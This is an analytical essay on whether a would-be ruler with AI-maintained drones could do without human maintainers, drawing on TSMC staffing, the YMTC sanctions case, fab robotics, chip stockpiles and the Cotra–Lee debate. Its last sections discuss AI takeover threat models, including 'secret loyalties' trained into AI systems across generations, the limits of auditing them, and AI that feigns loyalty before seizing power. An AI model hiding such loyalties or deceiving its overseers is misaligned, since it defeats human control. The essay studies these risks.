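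TSMC's total headcount is a poor guide to how many people one fab needs. The company lists nine fabs in Taiwan and five manufacturing subsidiaries abroad, an average of about 6,500 employees each. That average includes researchers, packaging workers and office staff, and TSMC's four largest fabs are enormous.

A ruler would also need far fewer kinds of chip. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, while a coercive system might manage with a few dozen. But the workforce wouldn't shrink in proportion, because a fab that makes one product still needs people who understand lithography, etching, polishing and the other steps in processing a wafer. If the fab had 100 specialisms and needed five people in each to cover all hours, it would need 500 specialists however little it produced.

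Skilled workers in chip factories learn mostly on the job. TSMC gave each employee an average of 90 hours of training in 2025, or about 11 working days. The company plans its training on the assumption that 70 percent of learning comes from experience, 20 percent from feedback and guidance, and 10 percent from courses. This split is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it is consistent with employees' average tenure of nearly nine years.

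TSMC's plant in Arizona shows how hard it is to move such experience to another country. The company has sent thousands of employees there, according to t.media, although sending manuals and drawings would have been much cheaper. Some employees may have gone to install equipment rather than to teach, but the new fabs still drew on experienced people whom the old ones also needed. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, describes a shortage of fab workers that could slow TSMC's expansion.

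### What happened when the toolmakers' engineers left

A fab also depends on field engineers from the companies that build its tools. They install and calibrate the tools and repair faults that the fab's own technicians can't. A field engineer may have seen the same fault in several other fabs, and can get parts, software and drawings from the manufacturer. The main toolmakers include ASML in the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

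In October 2022, the US government restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Within days, three American toolmakers had begun withdrawing staff from YMTC, China's most advanced maker of memory chips, or were preparing to, according to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory*. The South China Morning Post reported that Lam and KLA had stopped their American engineers from supporting tools that Chinese customers had already installed, and that ASML was still working out which fabs the rule covered. It also reported that Lam's chief executive told investors the company had "ceased shipments and support as required".

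YMTC had tried to buy as many tools and spare parts as it could before the rules took effect. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* pointed out that the company would still have to install them, and that outsiders didn't know whether its engineers could service the foreign machines.

YMTC's fab kept running. In 2023, YMTC was working with Chinese companies to copy crucial parts for its Lam machines, two people familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post. By September 2024, it had switched major production steps to tools from the Chinese toolmakers AMEC, Naura and Piotech, and had introduced 232-layer designs that could compete with those of foreign rivals, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024). It still relied on ASML and Lam for key tools.

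Expansion suffered more than existing production. 3DTested's *China's premier memory maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions* reports an assessment by the analysis firm TechInsights that foreign toolmakers had completely stopped servicing YMTC's fab in Wuhan. YMTC would have to use research engineers to adjust its production tools, which would delay mass production of new chips. Local staff could therefore partly replace the toolmakers' field engineers, but only by leaving other skilled work undone.

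The quality of the replacement tools is disputed. TechInsights took apart a later YMTC chip, found a simpler design, and concluded that YMTC was compensating for immature Chinese equipment, which spoiled more chips. YMTC replied that the change in the number of layers was unrelated to any particular equipment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *YMTC Refines Chip Tech With Chinese Tools, TechInsights Says* (2024). YMTC later planned a trial production line with only Chinese tools for the second half of 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* described as more than analysts thought possible at the time.

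YMTC lost engineers, new machines and spare parts at the same time, so we can't tell from its case how much damage came from losing the engineers alone. The cut-off was also incomplete for China as a whole. *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (Reuters, 2025) reports that Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of advanced equipment in 2024, partly because Japanese and Dutch rules were looser than American ones. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) argued that parts and servicing from allied countries still helped advanced Chinese fabs maintain their tools.

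The result is fairly encouraging for a ruler in the short run. The fab survived the loss of its most specialised outside help, but it had kept its own workforce and could turn to a large national industry. A country with one fab and no toolmakers would have much less help available.

### Robots and AI inside the fab

Lam now sells Dextro, a mobile robot with an arm and interchangeable attachments for three maintenance tasks that its engineers and customers do by hand. One is fitting parts that wear out, which Dextro does more than twice as accurately as a person, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. Lam also claims that repeatable maintenance can reduce wasted parts, labour and production time, according to The Robot Report. A Samsung executive praised Dextro's "error-free maintenance".

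These claims come from a manufacturer and its customer, and they cover a few planned tasks on etching tools. This work suits a robot because, like swapping replaceable modules, it is the same every time. A person still has to work out why a chamber performs badly after it has been serviced correctly.

Tools from different manufacturers need different attachments and programs, so common standards would make them easier to automate. Shim's *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group* describes an industry group that has been developing such standards since 2024 or earlier and aims for complete automation.

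Samsung has the boldest target. It wants fabs without any human workers by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*. When that article appeared, Samsung's new sensing system could automatically manage only how evenly plasma acts across a wafer. The article puts the investment in smart sensors and similar projects at tens of millions of won, or tens of thousands of dollars, so either the investment was tiny or the unit is wrong.

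Samsung's later plans are much larger. Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics to push shift to AI-driven autonomous factories by 2030* describes robots that would run production lines, carry materials and assemble products. NVIDIA has announced that more than 50,000 of its processors will power a Samsung system for predictive maintenance and autonomous fabs. Neither plan shows that a fab can run without people yet.

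Like the ruler, Samsung may want to reduce its workers' leverage. Saleem's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* links the target to a dispute over bonuses that the company's chip workers won. This is a trade journalist's interpretation, but Samsung has an obvious interest in avoiding strikes, which are expensive for a fab that normally never stops.

TSMC already uses machine learning to detect failing equipment, inspect wafers and find the causes of defects. It also uses "virtual metrology", which estimates a wafer's properties from the tool's sensor readings so that fewer wafers need measuring. It is adding generative AI to speed up engineers' analysis. Even with these systems, TSMC's workforce is still growing. Its staff grew 8 percent in 2025, while its revenue rose 32 percent. Each employee therefore brought in more money, but higher prices or a shift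 to more expensive chips could explain much of that.

### If every chip worker disappeared

In a debate with Ajeya Cotra, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

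YMTC faced a much milder version of this. Its own engineers stayed, and they could ask Chinese toolmakers for help. In Lee's version, the toolmakers' staff have disappeared too, so no one is left who has repaired a lithography machine.

Cotra gives two replies. First, AI companies will have trained their systems to do this work before anyone disappears, because automating it is profitable. Second, future AI may be intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

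Lee doubts that the profits would be so large. He expects that most routine tasks in fabs are already automated, and that removing the remaining people would save their wages but not make the fab run much faster. TSMC's figures give him some support. It shipped the equivalent of 15 million wafers in 2025, or about 166 per employee. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 11 hours of labour per wafer, or little more than a minute per chip if each wafer yields 500 chips. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more fabs. Demand for AI chips exceeds TSMC's capacity, and a shortage of trained people makes expansion harder. The staff shortage reported at TSMC supports her point about staffing.

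Training AI to do a fab's work requires access to that work. Between 2013 and 2025, TSMC's employees registered 656,387 trade secrets with the company. So more of a fab's knowledge is written down than the thought experiment implies, but it is in private files that ordinary AI systems haven't been trained on. TSMC could train a system on those files and its machines' records. A ruler without his own advanced fab would have to steal them or buy the finished system from a supplier.

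Trial and error is much faster for some faults than for others. If an etching tool removes too much material, a test wafer shows it within hours, and an AI could try dozens of settings in a week. Other faults appear only when the finished chip fails an electrical test. If a wafer takes three months to finish, the AI gets four attempts a year at problems where each attempt depends on the last result. A very capable AI would need fewer attempts, but it couldn't shorten the three months. It can run many wafers in parallel and learn from partly finished ones, which helps if it has good guesses about what to vary.

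Lee's scenario is also probably harsher than what a ruler would face, since some workers would stay for money or out of fear. A ruler content with 20-year-old chip designs could use simpler machines with wider tolerances, which an AI might learn to run long before it could match TSMC.

### How long a ruler could live on stored chips

A ruler might not need a fab for many years if he bought enough chips in advance. For a fleet of constant size,

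spares needed = number of devices × share lost each year × years.

A force of 10,000 drones and cameras that loses 20 percent of them a year needs 2,000 replacements a year, or 20,000 over ten years. If 5 percent of the stored chips also spoiled each year, the force would need to start with about 26,800 chips.

This is a tiny quantity by the industry's standards. If each device needs a one-square-centimetre chip, and a wafer yields 500 working chips, 20,000 chips take 40 wafers. TSMC ships that many in less than two minutes. Even if each device needs 20 such chips, the whole ten-year stock is about half an hour of TSMC's output.

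If the force lost 20 percent of its devices a month in heavy fighting, instead of 20 percent a year, 20,000 spares would last only ten months. The chips would also be useless without circuit boards, motors, and people or machines to assemble the parts. A ruler would do better to store finished electronic modules, unless he expected to change the design.

Cheap older chips suit this strategy. Many fabs can make them, a smuggler can carry thousands in a suitcase, and engineers can sometimes salvage them from household goods. The small recognition models that Ukrainian companies favour already run on cheap chips. But if a new model needed more computing power to recognise disguised vehicles, the whole stock of working chips could become obsolete.

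The processors in data centres, which train those models and run coding agents, are more expensive and come from fewer suppliers. Microsoft's seabed experiment gives a rough idea of how long servers last. Its failure rates work out at about 0.9 percent over two years under water and 7.4 percent on land. If failures continued at these rates and nobody replaced anything, 68 percent of the servers on land and 95 percent of those on the seabed would still work after ten years.

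Those figures cover failures of whole servers from any cause, and the servers date from 2018. AI processors use much more power and often run near full load, so they could fail faster. If they failed at twice the rate of the servers on land, 46 percent would survive for ten years. A ruler who needed 1,000 working processors throughout could run about 2,200 from the start, or keep the extra ones switched off until he needed them.

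A stock of 1,200 extra processors at $30,000 each would cost $36 million, and 20,000 drone chips at $20 each would cost $400,000. Most states could afford both, if foreign governments let them buy the processors. The stock would keep a state's machines running, but with technology from the year of purchase, while an opponent who could still buy from a working chip factory would be training models on processors up to ten years newer.

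## How few people would be enough, and what power they would hold

A ruler who relies on a stockpile of chips will still need the people who make them when the stockpile runs out. The number of people he needs therefore depends on how far back along the supply chain the count goes and how long his machines have to last, though under the strictest definition of independence he would need no one.

### Three degrees of independence

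In January 2026, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the power grid and data centers. Eventually they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and etch new chips.

Her definition depends on what AI does as well as what it could do. If AI could run power plants through robots but companies still left that work to people, the AI systems might lose electricity before they could build the robots.

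A weaker condition is that the AI depends on a small workforce it directs. The workers do the physical jobs that robots can't, and the AI supplies the expertise. An even weaker condition is that a few loyal specialists keep a coercive system running inside an ordinary economy.

| Condition | Who does the maintenance | What other people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI | AI and robots | Nothing |
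| AI with a directed workforce | AI, robots and people who follow the AI's instructions | Nothing, because the workforce includes everyone the AI needs |
| Coercive system with a few specialists | The ruler's specialists, with or without AI | Chips, motors, electricity and everything else he can buy |

The coercive system with a few specialists is by far the easiest for a ruler to achieve. Ten people might keep his drones flying if he can buy motors from a company that also supplies toy makers. Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone, and thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

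In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring how much output a sector would lose if all its people left. In farming she puts the loss at 100 percent, however good the tractors are. In her terms, a sector reaches "adequacy" when its machines could first produce anything without people. At "parity", losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would increase output. A ruler may need little more than adequacy from his automated maintenance, because badly maintained drones can still be enough against people who have no drones.

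### What NASA meant by closure

An economy that needs nothing from outside has to make every part of every machine in it, including the machines that make the parts. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of a NASA study from 1980, calls this property closure. The study's engineers sketched a 100-ton factory that would land on the Moon and, once set up, produce its own weight in components every year. For full closure, the factory would have to make every kind of part it needed, process all its own materials, generate its own power and control all the work.

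Engineers can fill a gap by adding a machine that makes the missing part, but the new machine has parts too. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires *m* new kinds on average. The total is then

1,000 + 1,000*m* + 1,000*m*² + … = 1,000 ÷ (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.5, the factory needs 2,000 kinds of part. If *m* is 0.9, it needs 10,000, and if *m* is 1 or more, the number grows without limit.

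Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that a system could supply 90 to 96 percent of its own needs in particular applications. The rest became known as "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team calculated that a lunar factory could get more than 90 percent of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. But getting all of them would take 45 kilograms of soil for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry.

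The team measured dependence by mass, with a figure called the Tukey ratio:

Tukey ratio = mass of supplies from outside ÷ mass of all supplies

If a ruler's factories make everything in a two-kilogram drone except 20 grams of chips, the ratio is 1 percent. By the weakest-link rule, he still can't build any drones without the chips. But a low ratio makes the missing parts easy to store or smuggle, so it is more useful for estimating how long a stockpile would last than for judging whether he needs one.

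The NASA team counted a factory that relied on supervisors on Earth as only partly closed, even if it made all its own parts. A ruler can stockpile ten years' worth of vitamin parts such as chips, but people's work is harder to store because engineers can't diagnose next year's faults in advance.

The study found no logical obstacle to full closure, noting that Earth's industrial economy already makes all its own machines, though people run it. But nobody has yet established how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

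### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In his 2026 debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he put the chance that it will never exist at 10 to 20 percent. These are personal judgements, and neither derived a date from a model.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks poor control software limits humanoid robots more than poor bodies do. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* supports her view, saying that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Cotra expects AI to take over AI research first, then use it to develop systems that can learn physical skills from far less data. After that, the main work left would be to build enough robots and put AI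 in control of them.

Lee thinks the bodies of humanoid robots are inadequate too, especially their hands and balance. He also worries about reliability and the cost of repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well, and the company has grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Once a humanoid can do what people do, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get to hundreds of millions that are cheap and easy to repair.

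In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust the trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. But they think output of 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 is plausible if humanoids become useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears for the joints.

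That would be well within Cotra's ten years, and she thinks a reasonably large AI civilisation would need millions of bodies. But the number at work also depends on how long they last:

robots at work = robots made per year × average working life in years

If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted five years, the robot workforce would eventually reach 50 million. If the robots broke after a week and nobody could repair them, only about 190,000 would be working at any time. Fast production would therefore resolve Lee's doubts about the number of robots, but not about repairing them. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the factories, and estimate that assembling 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

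Lee has two further reasons for doubt: tacit knowledge, which he illustrated with the vanished chip workers, and the scattered locations of the jobs robots can't do. He expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person to do the rest, but that person has to be at a particular mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space. If 20,000 such sites each need someone on hand day and night, and covering each post takes five people, that requires 100,000 people, even if each site has only a few minutes' work a day. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing.

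This disagreement leads to very different estimates of how many people AI would need to direct. Lee thinks AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything themselves, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, but nobody has counted them. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time.

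Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, concludes that complete independence could take more than a century with current technology. That is weak evidence for Lee's side, because Yamakawa had language models rate the difficulty of each step.

Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoids manufacturers build and what the robots can do. Lee would also watch how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. He says a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots' hands were poor. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if machines didn't take over more of the work in chip factories and power stations. She would count a boom in specialised robots as progress, but if few of the new robots were humanoids, Lee would take it as a sign that people were keeping the last 1 percent of the work.

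### The case that maintainers restrain rulers

A ruler can't count on replacing tens of millions of people, but he doesn't have to, because most of them also work for everyone else. What matters to him is whether the people who keep his own machines running could stop him. The argument that they could has five premises:

1. The coercive system needs maintenance.
2. The maintenance needs people.
3. Those people can refuse to do it.
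4. The ruler can't replace them in time.
5. The system fails before he has won.

The argument works only if all five are true. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 33 percent. In reality they are connected. For example, a short crisis gives the ruler less time to train replacements but also makes the machines less likely to fail before it ends.

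A ruler can put off maintenance for a while by replacing broken machines with stored ones, though the processors that run his AI will also wear out, after about five to seven years according to an essay from the research group AI Impacts. He could also go back to using soldiers with rifles, which need very little maintenance, but then he would again depend on people who might refuse to shoot.

AI and robots could eventually do the maintenance themselves. They can already do part of the software work and a few planned hardware jobs, and the NASA study suggests that the last few percent will be the hardest to automate. The remaining need for human workers protects the public less than it seems to. As long as the ruler can buy parts, people in foreign factories may do that work without knowing that he is their customer.

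### Whether a few people would refuse

Davidson and colleagues regard people's unwillingness to carry out illegal or immoral orders as one of history's main checks on power. This check is weaker when a ruler needs only a few people, because he can choose them. AI Impacts argues that enslaving or persuading everyone whose skills an AI needs would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group. That argument is reasonable for an AI that needs the world's whole chip industry, but it doesn't apply to a ruler who needs only ten maintainers.

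Suppose 1,000 people could do the work, and 30 percent of them would refuse to support a massacre. If the ruler picks ten at random, the chance that none of them would refuse is about 3 percent. If he first screens all 1,000 and excludes 90 percent of those who would refuse, 30 refusers remain among 730 candidates. The chance that none of his ten would refuse then rises to about 66 percent. If any eight of the ten screened people can do all the work, refusals have less than a 1 percent chance of stopping him. These figures assume that people decide independently, but ten colleagues who trust one another might persuade each other to stop.

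Small groups are also cheap to bribe. Paying ten people a million dollars each costs $10 million a year, while paying 10,000 people the same amount costs $10 billion. Ten people are also easier to threaten, since it is easier to watch ten families than 10,000.

But bribes and threats are better at getting engineers to show up than at getting them to work well. A frightened engineer can take three days over a one-day repair, or put off fixing a fault, and a ruler who can't read code may not be able to tell. He could have two engineers check each other, though this takes more people and fails if they agree to cover for one another. The ten engineers will also know how much he needs them and can demand more. If they use that power only to get personal rewards, such as a villa, the ruler can still shoot protesters.

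Some maintainers will never face the choice, because nobody tells them what their work is for. A programmer who corrects the way a shared library handles late battery readings may be helping both delivery drones and police drones. A technician who repairs a chipmaking tool can't know where the chips will go. A ruler can also divide secret work into pieces that look harmless on their own.

If these people heard news of a massacre, some would work out their part in it. Davidson and colleagues cite research on corporate whistleblowers, who make it harder for companies to behave unethically without being caught. But a maintainer of shared software can't easily withhold a fix from one user, whereas a company can cut off a single customer. American toolmakers did this to the Chinese chipmaker YMTC, though they were obeying a government.

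### Whether refusal would come in time

Even if guided novices could start before the machines failed, a ruler couldn't be sure these replacements were good enough until they had done the work.

AI Impacts makes a similar point about an AI that might kill everyone who maintains it. Unless the AI had first tested every skill it needed, it would be risking its own survival, and people would probably notice tests on the scale of running a power grid or a chip factory. A ruler could run a smaller test by sending his mechanics on leave for a month and seeing what breaks. But a month without failures is little evidence about faults that appear once a year, and the mechanics would learn from the test that he was thinking of replacing them.

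The mechanics might respond by writing less down. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might delay AI's independence to keep its bargaining power, and warns that this could entrench conflict between people and AI. The mechanics would run a similar risk. They would be harder to replace at first, but the ruler would have more reason to spend money on replacing them.

The assumption that the system will fail before the ruler wins is weakest in a coup, which may be over before any machine needs servicing. The maintainers could still refuse to prepare the machines beforehand, but only if they knew a coup was coming.

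A ruler who wants to stay in power for years will still need maintenance, but victory weakens the maintainers' position. During a crisis, they may be able to side with a parliament, a court or a rival general. Afterwards there may be nobody left to defect to, and the ruler has years to train successors. Maintainers therefore have the most power in a contest that lasts for months with an uncertain outcome, such as a long wave of protests or a civil war, when machines also break faster than in peacetime.

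### Dependence on the AI that does the maintenance

If AI does all the maintenance and the ruler dismisses his last engineer, the AI can still change the software in every drone. Whoever controls the AI may therefore also control the drones.

Davidson and colleagues describe how this could happen through a "secret loyalty", where an AI system appears to serve its owner while working for somebody else. Unlike a system with a simple backdoor, which misbehaves when it receives a few particular inputs, a secretly loyal system would pursue that other person's interests in whatever situation arose. Testers therefore couldn't find the problem just by searching for a trigger.

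They consider an executive at a leading AI company the person most likely to create such a loyalty. If AI had already replaced most of the company's researchers, the executive could order it to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems, and few people would be in a position to notice. That generation would then build it into its successors. The ruler might test a maintenance system carefully when he bought it, but this could be years after the loyalty was first built into an earlier generation. The AI could also plant the same weakness in all the software it maintained, so that even a drone with no loyalty of its own could be taken over.

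This has not happened, as far as anyone knows. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, and the known examples of AI trained to deceive were basic and easy to discover. Detection may also improve. Auditors can test a model's behaviour on many inputs, study its internal workings and search its training data for signs of tampering. But a ruler who buys the best available AI from a company may have only weaker AI to audit it with, and the company may not let him see the training data.

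He could divide the work among suppliers. Suppose each of three suppliers maintains a third of his drones and has an independent 5 percent chance of providing a system that is secretly loyal to someone else. The chance that at least one system is disloyal rises to 14 percent, but the chance that all three are disloyal is only about one in 8,000. However, Davidson and colleagues think competition could force all three suppliers to build their systems with the same leading company's AI. The chance of losing the whole fleet could then be 5 percent again, as with a single supplier.

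Running the AI on his own computers would stop a supplier from switching it off, but it wouldn't remove a loyalty trained into it. Training his own model from scratch would be safer if he had people able to do it, but he would then depend on those people, who could build in a loyalty of their own.

Some of this power could restrain a ruler. An executive with secret control of the drones might ground them before a massacre, but might equally use them to take power. The public would depend on one person whose role it didn't know about, instead of many engineers, any of whom might object. A publicly known safeguard would be better. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups. A maintenance system built this way could refuse as a conscientious engineer does now, but a ruler planning a coup would look for a supplier whose AI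 would comply.

The AI might also serve no human. Davidson and colleagues warn that people could stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims. The coup might succeed and the new ruler govern for a time before the systems took power for themselves.
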